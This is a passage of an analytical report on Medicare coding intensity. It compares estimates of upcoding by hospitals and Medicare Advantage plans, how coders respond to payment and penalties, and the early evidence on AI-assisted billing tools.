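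Stays at the highest level rose 41 percent between 2011 and 2019, from 17.2 to 24.2 per 1,000 residents. The model predicted a rise of 13 percent. The average length of stay didn't change. The use of some diagnosis codes grew very quickly. Among patients admitted for heart failure, the share with a code for one acute form of it rose from 2.7 percent in 2016 to 20.6 percent in 2019, after official guidance in 2017 on how to use such codes.

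The effect on payment was much smaller than one would expect from these figures. Many stays were already at the highest level, and moving a stay there from the level below changes only part of its weight. Crespin and colleagues estimated that the extra coding raised Medicare's average weight by 2.0 percent over the eight years, or about a quarter of a percent a year.

Crespin and colleagues call their estimate an upper bound, since some patients may have been sicker in ways that discharge records don't capture. But parts of their method could make it too low. Their measure of earlier illnesses, which comes from diagnoses that hospitals report, rose by 14 percent from 2011 to 2015 and by 19 percent from 2016 to 2019. If hospitals were recording those illnesses more fully too, the model would count some coding growth as a real increase in illness. They also had to assume no growth between 2015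 and 2016, when hospitals switched to a new set of diagnosis codes.

They also didn't count cases that hospitals moved to a different type of stay. Sepsis shows how this could matter. *Trends in Diagnosis Related Groups for Inpatient Admissions* found that between 2012 and 2016 shifts in coding raised the average payment in 15 of 20 families of related DRGs, and that changes in assigned DRGs added at least $1.2 billion to payments in 2016. But in the sepsis family, the shifts lowered the average payment by $344 per case, possibly because hospitals began to classify milder infections as sepsis. That would lower the family's average even as it raised the payment for each of those patients.

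Hospitals objected to the study by Crespin and colleagues as they had to the earlier estimates. In *Missing the Forest for the Trees*, a response from the Federation of American Hospitals, May argues that care and the patients admitted had changed. The American Hospital Association told Axios that less complex care had moved out of hospitals and that five states were a limited sample (*Hospital billing practices won billions in extra payments, study finds*, 2024). Losing simpler cases would raise the share of stays at the highest level but not the number of such stays per 1,000 residents, which rose by 41 percent. An older or sicker population could raise that number, and the model can adjust for this only as far as the records allow.

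Little of the growth appears to be fraud. Crespin and colleagues associate $4.6 billion with all the extra coding in 2019. They cite an estimate that auditors detected about $650 million a year in fraudulent upcoding in this part of Medicare, though that figure leaves out any fraud the auditors missed.

### A jump and then a drift

The table puts the estimates in order. Those for 1986 to 1988 and for 2011 to 2019 are partly calculated from the published figures.

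| Period | Coding growth per year | How researchers measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 1984, first launch | 2.8% | Breakdown of the rise in the index |
| 1986–87 | about 0.7 points | Recoded charts |
| 1987–88 | about 1.7 points | Recoded charts |
| Fiscal 2008, second launch | 3.5% | Old and new formula on the same claims |
| Fiscal 2009 | 2.7% | Old and new formula on the same claims |
| Fiscal 2010 | 0.8% | Old and new formula on the same claims |
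| 2011–19 | about 0.25% | Actual against predicted severity |

After the second launch, coding creep was fast at first and then slowed. It added about 6 percent to payments in three years, then about 2 percent in the eight years from 2011. The two estimates use different methods, and the later one misses some kinds of upcoding, but actual later growth would have to be about eight times the estimate to match the early pace. The early figure is also uncertain. Cook and Averett, whom Crespin and colleagues cite, put the effect of the 2008 change at 3 percent, about half the official estimate. Even at 3 percent, the early pace would be about four times the later one.

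The drift is too uneven to describe with one rate. It seems to have more than doubled between 1987 and 1988, well after the first launch. In the later period, hospitals got new diagnosis codes, new guidance on using them and electronic records, any of which may have created new opportunities for coding growth. Growth after the 2008 launch fell by about a quarter in the second year and by about 70 percent in the third, so an exponential curve, which assumes a constant proportional decline, fits poorly.

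The size of the jump depends partly on how much more heavily hospitals can code. In 2008 CMS introduced the same severity levels for long-term care hospitals, which treat patients who need extended stays. Their coding growth over the first two years was 2.5 percent, less than half that of ordinary hospitals. MedPAC had expected a smaller effect because a larger share of long-term care hospitals' cases were already at the highest levels.

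CMS based its forecast for ordinary hospitals on earlier formula changes. The forecast was about a ninth below the 5.4 percent that CMS and MedPAC both measured through 2009, and about a fifth below MedPAC's estimate through 2010. That is fairly close for a prediction made before any hospital had used the new system, although the people who made the forecast and the measurement expected hospitals to respond.

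## Measuring coding growth in Medicare Advantage

Unlike hospitals, private plans have a comparison group in fee-for-service Medicare, but it consists of different people. *Measuring Coding Intensity in the Medicare Advantage Program* (Kronick and Welch, 2014) describes the ideal test, which would randomly assign half of a large group of beneficiaries to private plans and half to fee-for-service, then compare their average scores. Nobody has run this experiment, so researchers have used several substitutes.

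Their estimates for the same year differ by several percentage points. But a method that gets the level wrong can still measure growth if its error stays about the same from year to year.

### From 90 to 109 percent in nine years

In 2004 Medicare began to base private-plan payments on diagnoses from doctors' offices as well as hospitals, and it finished phasing in the new system in 2007. Kronick and Welch used the 2004 formula's weights to score beneficiaries for every year from 2004 to 2013. The average private-plan score was 90.2 percent of the fee-for-service average in 2004 and 109.1 percent in 2013.

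That is a rise of 18.9 points in nine years, or 2.1 points a year. The paper gives 2.2 because it measures the difference between the average scores, not their ratio. The private-plan average rose by 0.305 and the fee-for-service average by 0.106, so the gap widened by 0.022 a year on a scale where the 2004 fee-for-service average is 1.0. The ratio grew slightly more slowly because its denominator, the fee-for-service average, also rose.

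The ratio could also rise for reasons other than coding, such as sicker people joining private plans. To check this, Kronick and Welch divided each year's change among people who stayed in the same program, people who switched, people new to Medicare and people who left it, mostly by dying. Over the nine years, the people who stayed widened the gap between the two averages by 0.024 a year, while the other groups together narrowed it by 0.003.

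Private-plan members do not appear to have been getting sicker faster than fee-for-service Medicare patients. Their death rate fell slightly faster. Kronick and Welch also used a national survey that asks beneficiaries how healthy they are and whether they have ever had diagnoses such as heart failure, stroke or cancer. They fitted a cost model to the answers of fee-for-service respondents, then used it to predict costs for both groups. From 2006 to 2011, the predicted cost for private-plan members stayed near 96 percent of that for fee-for-service patients. The survey answers aren't fully independent of coding, since a member who learns of a diagnosis from a plan's nurse may report it, but this would have raised the ratio, which stayed flat.

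If the true ratio was 96 percent for the whole period, private-plan scores would have been 6 percent too low in 2004 and 14 percent too high in 2013. Nearly a third of the 18.9-point rise would then have made the average score more accurate, because insurers were still learning to report office diagnoses and had been coding less completely than fee-for-service doctors. Kronick and Welch raise the possibility of such "catching up" but couldn't say how much of the growth it explains. The calculation is rough because the survey covers only a few conditions, but it fits one outside estimate. If the ratio rose in a straight line, inflation in 2010 would have been about 7 percent. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, estimated between 4.8 and 7.1 percent for that year.

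The growth also sped up. The score of a person who stayed in fee-for-service Medicare rose by about 0.088 a year, because people gain diagnoses as they age. For people who stayed in private plans, the yearly rise was 0.106 in 2004–06, 0.119 in 2006–10 and 0.132 in 2010–13. The excess over fee-for-service more than doubled, from 0.018 to 0.044. Hospitals showed the opposite pattern after 2008, with most of their coding growth in the first two years. The slow phase-in of the payments probably explains part of the difference. Insurers also depend on doctors to record diagnoses, and may have needed years to build programs to collect more of them.

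The rate also depends on the formula. The formula introduced in 2014 dropped or narrowed several of the most heavily coded categories. With its weights, the ratio rose from 88 to 102 percent, or about 1.6 points a year. About a quarter of the growth measured with the older weights therefore came from codes that the newer formula counts less or not at all.

### What happens when someone joins a private plan

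Comparing growth rates can't show how much higher a person's score is in a private plan than it would be in fee-for-service Medicare. It can also mislead if the health of people who choose private plans changes over time. *Upcoding* (Geruso and Layton, 2015) makes both criticisms and proposes avoiding these problems by measuring the average score of everyone in a county, whichever program they are in.

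Suppose a county has 1,000 people in fee-for-service Medicare with an average score of 1.00. A hundred of the healthiest, who average 0.70, move to private plans. The fee-for-service average rises to 1.03 because healthy people have left. But if the plans code the newcomers as their old doctors did, the county average across both programs is still 1.00, because selection only moves people between programs. If the county average rises as people move, either the plans are coding more heavily or the whole county got sicker at the same time.

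Private enrollment grew quickly after 2006, and much faster in some counties than in others. Geruso and Layton found that when the private plans' share of a county rose by 10 percentage points, the county's average score rose by 0.64 percentage points. Since only a tenth of the people had moved, each mover's score must have risen by about 6.4 percent. A real decline in health is a poor explanation for an effect this large, which would be equivalent to 39 percent of the people in a market developing diabetes. The timing also supports coding as the explanation. Risk scores use the previous year's diagnoses, so private-plan coding should affect scores a year after enrollment changes, and Geruso and Layton built their test around that delay.

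They checked the result on people in Massachusetts who turned 65 and moved from commercial insurance to Medicare. The gap in scores between people who later chose a private plan and those who chose fee-for-service was stable before 65, then jumped once people entered Medicare.

Geruso and Layton estimate that the effect grows to 8.7 percent by a member's second year and reaches 16 percent in plans owned by doctors or hospitals. The second-year increase may come from codes accumulating on a patient's record the longer the patient stays with a plan, or from the whole industry getting better at finding codes, which would raise everyone's score from one year to the next. The cause matters for a forecast because accumulation alone would stop raising the program's average once its mix of new and long-standing members is stable. If the industry is improving, the average keeps rising, since each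 year's newcomers start higher than the last.

*Comparing Diagnostic Coding Intensity for Medicare Advantage and Fee for Service* (2019), by Hayford and Burns, allows a rough test. It is also the source of the earlier growth rate of 1.2 percent a year for continuing members. Hayford and Burns followed people who were all in fee-for-service Medicare in 2008, some of whom switched to private plans over the next five years. They estimated that switching raised a person's score by 5.0 percent in 2009 and by 8.3 percent in 2012.

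Someone who joined Medicare Advantage in 2009 and stayed would have a score 8.8 percent above the fee-for-service level by 2012 (1.050 × 1.012³ = 1.088). Someone who joined in 2012 would already be 8.3 percent above it. Three more years of membership add only half a point, so most of the growth over these years came from change across the industry. The effect of joining rose by 1.1 points a year, close to the growth among continuing members.

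Geruso and Layton's result is consistent with a larger role for accumulation, since the gain of 2.3 points between the first and second year is about twice the industry trend. But a later study by Jacobs and Layton, which MedPAC cites, also found that scores rose rapidly from one group of entrants to the next. Accumulation seems to raise scores early in a person's membership, while the long-run rise seems to come mostly from insurers improving their methods.

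### MedPAC's demographic method

The longest current series comes from MedPAC, which compares the two programs' risk scores after allowing for differences in who their members are:

coding intensity = (private-plan risk score / fee-for-service risk score) / (private-plan demographic score / fee-for-service demographic score) − 1

The demographic score predicts a person's cost from age, sex, eligibility for Medicaid (public insurance for people with low incomes) and whether the person lives in an institution such as a nursing home. It uses no diagnoses, so coding can't change it. If private plans had older members, both ratios would rise and the effect would cancel out. MedPAC attributes the remaining difference to coding.

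After MedPAC adjusted both programs to the private plans' mix of Medicaid and institutional members, the average 2024 risk scores of continuing members without end-stage kidney disease were 1.186 in private plans and 1.028 in fee-for-service. Their demographic scores were nearly equal, at 1.004 and 1.005. MedPAC calculates a coding intensity of 15.4 percent from the unrounded figures. People new to Medicare have no diagnoses on file, so their coding intensity is zero by definition. They make up 4.4 percent of the weight, which lowers the overall figure to the 14.7 percent given earlier.

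This method is simple, but its results depend heavily on who is in the comparison group. Kronick and Chua, who developed it, used public data to estimate that private-plan scores in 2019 were 20.0 percent too high. *Improving MedPAC's estimate of Medicare Advantage coding intensity* (Johnson, 2023) reports that MedPAC got 11.4 percent with complete records and some changes to the method. Most of the reduction, 5.6 points, came from removing people with only hospital coverage from the fee-for-service average. These people can't join private plans, and their low scores had made private-plan scores look more inflated.

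MedPAC previously used a different method, which matched people by age, sex and length of enrollment and compared how much their scores had grown. Johnson gives results for the original and revised versions of that method and for the demographic method.

| Method | 2019 | 2021 | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched groups, original | 9.1% | 10.8% | 0.9 points |
| Matched groups, revised | 11.0% | 13.2% | 1.1 points |
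| Demographic | 11.4% | 14.1% | 1.4 points |

Growth rates are calculated from the other two columns. The choice of method changes the 2021 level by 3.3 points and the yearly growth by half a point, so errors in the method can still affect the growth rate.

The demographic method also assumes that people of the same age, sex, Medicaid eligibility and institutional status are equally healthy in both programs. If private-plan members are healthier, as the survey ratio of 96 percent suggests, the method understates coding. The available tests either suggest that it does or show little effect. Adding race to the demographic score raised MedPAC's 2024 estimate under V24 by 0.7 points. In a study MedPAC cites, Oseran and colleagues used lab results to compare people of similar age and sex. They found that obesity and chronic kidney disease were no more common in private plans than in fee-for-service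 Medicare, although diabetes was. Yet Kronick and colleagues found that insurers reported obesity 96 percent more often and moderate kidney disease 56 percent more often than fee-for-service doctors did.

### The series from 2015 to 2026

MedPAC has since excluded Puerto Rico, which lowered its estimates by about 1 point, and added members with end-stage kidney disease, which had little effect. The table gives its current figures, including projections for 2025 and 2026.

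| Year | Private-plan scores above fee-for-service | Left after the deduction | Weight of V28 in the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 10% | 4% | none |
| 2016 | 8% | 2% | none |
| 2017 | 8% | 2% | none |
| 2018 | 10% | 3% | none |
| 2019 | 11% | 4% | none |
| 2020 | 12% | 5% | none |
| 2021 | 13% | 7% | none |
| 2022 | 17% | 10% | none |
| 2023 | 17% | 10% | none |
| 2024 | 14% | 8% | one third |
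| 2025 (projected) | 12% | 6% | two thirds |
| 2026 (projected) | 10% | 4% | all |

Inflation fell or stayed flat in two periods, 2015 to 2017 and after 2023, and both coincide with changes to the formula. CMS finished phasing in an earlier revision in 2016, and in 2017 it began to account for Medicaid eligibility more accurately, which removed about a point from the gap.

MedPAC estimates that inflation under V24 rose by an average of 1.6 points a year from 2019 to 2023, but the growth was uneven. Inflation rose by about a point a year through 2021, jumped by about 4 points in 2022 and then barely changed. The 2022 scores are based on diagnoses from 2021, the second year of the pandemic, and MedPAC considers its estimates for 2022 and 2023 atypical. It now bases its projections on the 0.7-point rise under V24 from 2023 to 2024.

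That choice, however, starts from one of the levels that MedPAC considers atypical. If the pandemic pushed the 2023 estimate up temporarily, growth in the following year would look too slow. Averaging from 2019 to 2024 reduces the influence of any one year and gives growth of 1.4 points a year.

### Higher estimates from other researchers

Several researchers put the level above MedPAC's. Kronick and colleagues applied the demographic method to risk scores they derived from insurers' records of patient visits, and got 10.1 percent for 2016 and 17.4 percent for 2021, compared with MedPAC's 8 and 13 percent. Over those years, their estimate grew by 1.5 points a year, while MedPAC's grew by 1 point a year. Jacobs and Layton, who studied people switching from fee-for-service to private plans, estimated 18.6 percent for 2021.

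Another estimate for 2021 is a difference in risk scores rather than a percentage. *Insurer-Level Estimates of Revenue From Differential Coding in Medicare Advantage* (2025) covers 193 insurers and, according to AJMC (2025), found that risk scores were 0.19 higher than they would have been under fee-for-service coding. If the members would otherwise have averaged between 1.0 and 1.1, the difference is 17 to 19 percent, in line with the other two academic estimates.

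Death rates provide a check that doesn't depend on diagnoses. If two plans report equally sick members, the one with fewer deaths has probably inflated its scores more. In *Coding Intensity Variation in Medicare Advantage*, Curto and colleagues used plans' death rates to infer how heavily each one coded and found average inflation of 8.4 percent in 2014. MedPAC describes that figure as slightly larger than its own, so the level of inflation in MedPAC's series looks conservative.

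Outside estimates of coding growth fall on both sides of MedPAC's. Jacobs and Kronick used prescription drug data to control for members' health and found that from 2008 to 2015 private-plan scores grew about 1 percent a year faster than fee-for-service scores. Kronick's *Projected Coding Intensity In Medicare Advantage Could Increase Medicare Spending* gives about 1.5 percent a year for the decade before it was published.

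### The insurers' objections and the CMS estimate

Insurers reject MedPAC's figures, partly by citing CMS. For 2026, CMS kept the deduction at the legal minimum of 5.9 percent and wrote that this minimum "is sufficient to reflect differences in coding patterns". AHIP's *CMS Effectively Rebuts MedPAC Estimates on Coding Intensity in Medicare* (2025), an article from the health insurers' trade association, treats the statement as a rejection of MedPAC's estimate, then 16 percent for 2025. But the passages that AHIP quotes contain no competing estimate. CMS has also applied exactly the legal minimum every year since 2014, while MedPAC's estimates for those years ranged from 8 to 17 percent, so the decision to keep the minimum is weak evidence of how large CMS thinks the difference is.

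In January 2026, Albanese and colleagues at CMS published an estimate that inflation of 1.5 to 2.0 percent would remain after the deduction. Buck (2026) contrasts this with MedPAC's earlier estimate of 10 percent and concludes that coding intensity is "in reality much smaller". Buck's memo, titled *MedPAC*, was published by the Better Medicare Alliance, which advocates for private plans.

The two numbers are based on different formulas. Adler, Feyman and Ippolito (2026) explain in *Contextualizing new estimates of coding intensity in Medicare advantage* that the CMS staff used 2022 data to calculate what scores would have been under V28. MedPAC's 10 percent describes 2022 under V24, the formula Medicare actually used to pay plans that year. The staff also reported that V28 would roughly halve an estimate made with a method like MedPAC's. Half of MedPAC's 17 percent is 8.5 percent, and the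 deduction would reduce that to about 2 percent. The CMS result therefore agrees closely with MedPAC's 2022 figure when both use V28.

MedPAC's projection for 2026 uses V28, but at 4 percent after the deduction it is still about twice the CMS figure of 1.5 to 2.0 percent for 2022. KFF attributes the difference to four more years of coding growth. Before the deduction, the CMS figure corresponds to gross inflation of 7.9 to 8.4 percent, while MedPAC projects 10.3 percent for 2026 for members without end-stage kidney disease. KFF's explanation would therefore require gross inflation to rise by about 2 points over four years, or roughly half a point a year.

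KFF's explanation therefore holds only if growth is slow. At 1.6 points a year, inflation under V28 would have exceeded 14 percent by 2026. MedPAC's projection assumes growth of 0.7 points a year after 2024, so the agreement isn't independent evidence that growth has slowed. Neither estimate allows for insurers adapting to V28 by looking for other codes. Adler and colleagues expect insurers to do this, so they think the CMS staff probably overstate how much V28 will achieve in practice.

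Buck also criticizes MedPAC for changing its methods, citing an industry report that a new methodology nearly quadrupled MedPAC's estimate of overpayments in 2024 with no change in the program. This objection is partly valid for the level of coding intensity. By Johnson's figures, the switch to the demographic method raised the 2021 estimate after the deduction from 4.9 to 8.2 percent. That is an increase of about two thirds, so the change in the coding method can't explain most of a nearly fourfold rise in estimated total overpayments. The switch also moved MedPAC's estimate closer to the academic estimates for that year, all of which are higher still.

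### A range for the growth rate

The table converts the estimates to a common unit, which is how much more private-plan scores grew each year than fee-for-service scores. The values for Kronick and colleagues and for MedPAC are calculated from their published figures.

| Estimate | Years | Extra growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Kronick and Welch, 2004 formula | 2004–13 | 2.1% |
| Kronick and Welch, 2014 formula | 2004–13 | 1.6% |
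| Hayford and Burns, continuing members | 2008–13 | 1.2% |
| Jacobs and Kronick | 2008–15 | 1.0% |
| Kronick and colleagues | 2016–21 | 1.3% |
| MedPAC, V24 | 2019–23 | 1.4% |
| MedPAC, V24 | 2023–24 | 0.6% |

The highest and lowest estimates are the least suitable for a general rate. The 2.1 percent estimate includes some catching up and comes from a formula with several categories that insurers found easy to fill. The 0.6 percent estimate covers one year, right after an unusual jump. The other estimates are between 1.0 and 1.6 percent, though they use different comparisons and cover different parts of two decades. They aren't fully independent, since Kronick contributed to several and all use fee-for-service Medicare as the reference population.

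Because the estimates all share that reference, they may understate how fast private-plan scores moved away from members' actual health. The average fee-for-service score also rose by about 1.1 percent a year from 2004 to 2013 under a fixed formula. Some of that rise probably reflects better recording rather than worse health, and the estimates miss an equal amount of coding growth in private plans. They still measure how fast the two programs' coding moved apart, which determines overpayment.

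A defensible range for coding growth in private plans under an unchanged formula is therefore 1.0 to 1.6 percent a year relative to fee-for-service Medicare. At that rate, scores that start out accurate would be 10 to 17 percent too high after ten years. The comparable estimate for hospitals from 2011 to 2019 was about a quarter of a percent. More years like 2024 would put the rate for private plans below the range, but MedPAC so far has only one year of actual scores under V28 to show whether the new formula has changed the rate.

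## Estimating how strongly coders respond to payment

How fast coding grows each year depends on the reward for an extra diagnosis, the cost of finding one and the risk of a penalty. In recent years coding has grown several times faster in private plans than in hospitals, but the growth rates alone don't show how much of the difference comes from the reward. To forecast erosion under another scoring rule, an analyst needs to know how much coding changes when only the reward changes.

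Coders' response to payment is hard to observe because Medicare normally raises the price of a DRG when its patients become more expensive to treat. If hospitals then report more patients in that DRG, they may be responding to the higher price or treating sicker people.

### The 1988 price change

In 1988 Medicare changed many DRG prices for reasons unrelated to any change in hospitals' costs. NBER's *How Hospitals Respond to Changes in Medicare Reimbursements* (2011) summarizes a study in which Leemore Dafny used these price changes to measure how hospitals respond. About 40 percent of DRGs came in pairs that covered the same illness. Hospitals put patients in the higher-paying top group if they were at least 70 or had a complication, and in the bottom group otherwise. Medicare's analysts found that age alone made little difference to cost, so the agency dropped the age rule and recalculated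 the weights. The average cost of the top groups rose because they no longer included older patients without complications.

Dafny and Dranove (2006) report in *Regulatory Exploitation and the Market for Corporate Control* that weights rose by an average of 11.3 percent in the top groups and fell by 6.2 percent in the bottom ones. They estimate the typical increase in the reward for recording a complication at about $550 per admission. The table shows the three most common pairs, with dollar amounts calculated from the weights and a typical 1988 base payment of $3,165.

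| Illness | Top weight, 1987 and 1988 | Bottom weight, 1987 and 1988 | Reward for a complication, old and new weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bronchitis and asthma | 0.845, 0.980 | 0.709, 0.715 | $429, $840 |
| Heart rhythm disorders | 0.814, 0.854 | 0.651, 0.591 | $513, $830 |
| Nutritional and metabolic disorders | 0.827, 0.926 | 0.698, 0.579 | $407, $1,098 |

The new rule also meant that recording a complication raised the payment for more patients. Before the change, a 75-year-old with asthma was in the top group with or without a complication. Afterward, the hospital got the higher payment only if it recorded one.

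Dafny examined a 20 percent sample of Medicare hospital stays from 1985 to 1991. Hospitals shifted patients toward the groups whose prices had risen, and collected an estimated $330 million to $425 million more a year. They shifted more patients in the pairs where the price gap between the two groups had widened most. That pattern is the best evidence that price caused the shift, since there is no reason to expect a general improvement in record-keeping to follow the price gaps.

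Dafny found little effect on the number of admissions or on the affected patients' costs, length of stay, surgeries, days in intensive care and deaths in the hospital. The hospitals spent the extra money on care but spread it across all their patients.

Dafny and Dranove's paper also gives a rough idea of how quickly hospitals responded. It defines a hospital's "room to upcode" as the increase in its average weight if it moved every patient in a bottom group to the matching top group. One unit of room is roughly 1 percent of Medicare revenue. The median hospital had room of 1.3 in 1987, 6.3 in 1988 and 5.7 in 1989, so hospitals used up about a tenth of the room between 1988 and 1989. Members of for-profit chains went from 6.0 to 4.8, using up about a fifth. Among independent hospitals, the average fell from 6.6 in 1988 to 5.0 in 1992, so about three quarters of the room remained after four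 years.

These fractions are rough. The 1988 figures probably include some early response to payment, and the independent hospitals of 1992 exclude those that had joined chains since 1988. The room also includes patients who had no complication, so a hospital that coded perfectly would still have some room left.

### Ownership and takeovers

Hospitals that faced the same prices responded very differently. Silverman and Skinner (2001), in *Are For-Profit Hospitals Really Different?*, studied pneumonia and respiratory infections, which doctors often find hard to tell apart. A respiratory infection paid the hospital about $2,000 more. Between 1989 and 1996, the share of these cases in the most expensive group rose by 10 percentage points at hospitals that remained nonprofit and by 37 points at hospitals that converted to for-profit ownership. At hospitals that were for-profit throughout, it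 rose by 23 points. (The abstract says "23 percent", but The Fiscal Times' *Incentives Spike Fee-for-Service Health Costs* (2012) gives the figure in points.)

Ownership doesn't fully explain upcoding, since Silverman and Skinner found some evidence that where for-profit hospitals dominated a market, the nonprofits there upcoded nearly as much. They may have copied the practice or felt financial pressure to do the same.

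The large rise at converted hospitals fits what Dafny and Dranove found about takeovers. From 1989 to 1992, independent hospitals with unusually large room to upcode were more likely to join a for-profit chain, and an increase of one standard deviation in room raised the probability by about 15 percent. Most of these hospitals hired the chain to manage them and kept their own assets. After joining, the hospitals' room to upcode shrank more than it did at similar hospitals that stayed independent. The difference was about 1 percent of Medicare inpatient revenue, or some $67,000 a year per hospital. Room to upcode did not predict joining a for-profit chain before 1988 or after 1992, and it never predicted joining a nonprofit one.

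Coding can therefore intensify even if no manager changes behavior, because managers who code more replace those who code lightly. A response measured in the first year after a price change will not include this effect.

Costs also differ between hospitals. Heavier coding takes trained staff and specialized software, and outside consultants can charge millions of dollars a year. A chain can spread those costs over many hospitals. In *How Do Hospitals Respond to Payment Incentives?*, Gowrisankaran, Joiner and Lin compared hospitals with and without electronic medical records after Medicare's 2007 reform of the DRGs. Those with electronic records documented relatively more of the top billing codes. If the two groups were otherwise similar, the same reward produced a larger response where recording a diagnosis cost less.

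### Insurers and the doctors who write the codes

A private insurer receives the payment for a diagnosis, but a doctor usually has to record it and may have no incentive to do so. Geruso and Layton found that insurers with more control over doctors get higher risk scores from them. They estimated that risk scores were inflated by 16 percent in plans owned by doctors or hospitals and by 6 percent in all other plans.

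Geruso and Layton found a similar pattern among types of plan. Scores were about 10 percent above fee-for-service Medicare in health maintenance organizations, which tend to have the closest ties to their doctors, and about 7 percent above it in the looser preferred provider organizations. The effect was smaller in private fee-for-service plans, most of which had no network during the study and paid doctors Medicare's standard rates for each procedure. Those plans could still review charts and send nurses to members' homes, but they couldn't pay doctors for coding. Geruso and Layton caution that plans with closer ties to doctors might produce higher scores for some other reason.

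An insurer can pass the incentive to a doctors' group by paying it a percentage of the insurer's Medicare revenue. At 80 percent, the obesity diagnosis that earned Mr. Smith's plan $1,968 would earn the group about $1,570. Other insurers send doctors a form listing conditions a patient probably has, and pay for each completed form or each code. MedPAC reports that one company is said to use a dashboard to compare the doctors' groups it owns by the chronic conditions they identify. Meyers and colleagues found that risk scores had risen 25 percent two years after a doctor joined a corporate practice, and 35 percent after five years.

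Unlike the hospital researchers, Geruso and Layton found no significant difference between for-profit and nonprofit plans. They also found almost no effect from local doctors' use of electronic records, although they couldn't rule out a small one. For private plans, control over the people who write the codes seems to matter more than for-profit status or electronic records.

An estimate of the average response describes few insurers well, because their coding varies widely even though they all face the same table of weights. In 2024, eight organizations coded on average more than 20 percent above fee-for-service levels. About half of all organizations, with only 16 percent of members, coded so lightly that the deduction left them underpaid. MedPAC had earlier found a disproportionate number of the heaviest coders in California and Florida, where payment by a share of revenue was also more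 common.

### What chart reviews and health assessments return

Chart reviews and health risk assessments together explain about half of the coding gap between private plans and fee-for-service Medicare. MedPAC counted the condition categories that one of these tools added in 2022 without any other record of a visit or treatment for the condition that year. The last column of the table shows the average payment per category.

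| | Chart reviews | Health risk assessments |
|---|---|---|
| Members with at least one condition identified | 12.0 million | 7.7 million |
| Categories identified | 33.2 million | 17.1 million |
| Categories found no other way | 9.0 million | 5.7 million |
| Resulting payments in 2023 | $24 billion | $15 billion |
| Payment per category found no other way | about $2,700 | about $2,600 |

The combined total is about $34 billion, less than the sum of the two columns, presumably because some conditions appeared in both. Home visits brought in only about 20 percent of the assessment money, although they have attracted much of the criticism of health assessments. The rest came from annual wellness visits and similar examinations, which fee-for-service patients can also have.

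MedPAC doesn't give the cost of a review, but it says the payments far exceed what some plans spend on the nurses and medical assistants who do the work. Geruso and Layton expect a plan to pay a contractor $1.00 to find codes worth $1.50 if it can, however competitive its market. A plan stops when the next chart would cost more to review than it is likely to return, so a model of the response has to include the cost of that last chart, which matters more than the average cost.

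*Comments on the CY 2027 Medicare Advantage Advance Rate Notice* (2026) is a letter from Arnold Ventures, a philanthropy that wants lower payments to private plans. It cites research on billions of records in which chart reviews added diagnoses in 97 percent of cases and removed them in the rest. Even honest reviews would add more diagnoses than they removed if doctors omit conditions more often than they invent them, but a share as high as 97 percent suggests that few insurers use the reviews to look for errors in their own favor. Several lawsuits make the same accusation.

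Fee-for-service doctors who share in savings also gain from coding more, but they can't use chart reviews or insurers' home assessments. That may help explain why they code less intensively than private plans, though CMS also lowers their reward by capping how much of an increase in their patients' scores it counts each year.

### Whether AI has made coding cheaper

Insurers were using AI to choose charts before the current generation of tools. MedPAC cites company documents from 2020 that describe software for finding the charts most likely to produce revenue. Growth rates measured since then therefore already include part of the effect of AI.

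The newer tools include AI scribes, which listen to a medical visit and draft the doctor's notes. According to HLTH (2026), some also scan the full chart for billable diagnoses that a doctor mentioned but never formally listed. Estimates of what the scribes bring in vary widely. *AI scribes, billing tools drive up healthcare costs* (Bruce, 2026), which summarizes a Peterson Health Technology Institute report, describes one health system that gained $1,004 per provider a month, or about $12,000 a year. One vendor advertises roughly $13,000 per clinician.

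A study at the University of California, San Francisco, found a much smaller effect. TechTarget reports that doctors who adopted a scribe billed 1.81 more relative value units a week, the units Medicare uses to price doctors' work, which came to about $3,044 a year per doctor. UCSF reports that they also saw 0.80 more patients a week, an increase of 2.8 percent, and that insurers did not deny more of their claims. The extra visits would explain the whole gain if an average visit were worth about 2.3 units. The lead author, A Jay Holmgren, says it is still unclear whether the doctors provided more services or coded differently. The doctors were volunteers from a single health system.

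The data firm Trilliant Health looked at billing for outpatient visits at six large health systems that had adopted AI scribes. Between 2018 and 2024, all six shifted toward higher-paying codes. In TechTarget's *How AI scribes are shifting coding intensity reimbursement*, a Trilliant researcher suggests that doctors had been coding too low before. That may be right, but the shift alone can't show that scribes caused it, because all six systems had adopted them.

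Insurers blame AI for a larger change in hospital billing. The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association estimates that AI-assisted coding added $942 million to its member insurers' costs through 2025 (Emerson, 2026, *Hospitals say they’re losing the AI billing war*). About $650 million of that came from secondary diagnoses that moved a stay into a higher-paying group, according to Bot Mutiny's *Blue Cross Blue Shield Group Says Hospital AI Coding Tools Helped Add* (2026). The association argues that software can easily find such diagnoses because a single lab value may be enough to support one, and says it saw no matching change in treatment. The American Hospital Association replied that the analysis "lacks the context" needed to judge the tools.

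The pattern looks like the response to the 1988 price change, with more recorded complications and little change in care. But hospitals were adding secondary diagnoses long before they had these tools, so the insurers' total probably includes some growth that would have happened anyway. In *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree* (LaPointe, 2026), the companies that sell the tools blame the billing system. Both sides could be right, since software can make diagnoses easier to find while the payment rule rewards reporting them.

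These studies measure revenue, so they don't show how much AI has lowered the cost of finding a diagnosis. They also mostly cover payments for visits and hospital stays, and a higher-paying visit code doesn't by itself raise a private plan's risk score. MedPAC's series shows no acceleration in private plans through 2024, but the 2024 scores are based on 2023 diagnoses. There is suggestive evidence of a faster pace in hospitals and doctors' offices, but still none for risk scores.

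### Audits and the expected penalty

Coders appear to respond to penalties as well as prices. Starting in 1992, the FBI nearly tripled the number of agents assigned to health care fraud within three years. A 1996 law added new penalties, and two large for-profit hospital chains eventually paid fraud settlements of $1.7 billion and $725 million. Silverman and Skinner report that upcoding of pneumonia dropped significantly after 1996, which they attribute to lawsuits and bad publicity. The settlements covered health care fraud in general, so their size doesn't measure the penalty for upcoding alone.

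Private plans have faced much weaker enforcement. CMS audits them by checking whether medical records support the diagnoses they submitted. For payment years through 2017, its method was to audit about 5 percent of contracts a year and check 201 members in each. The audits of 2007 payments covered 37 contracts and found overpayment rates well above 10 percent in most of them. CMS collected only for the 7,437 members it had checked, so it recovered just $13.7 million. It did not audit payments for 2008 through 2010. Of 90 audits of payments for 2011 through 2013, 71 found net overpayments.

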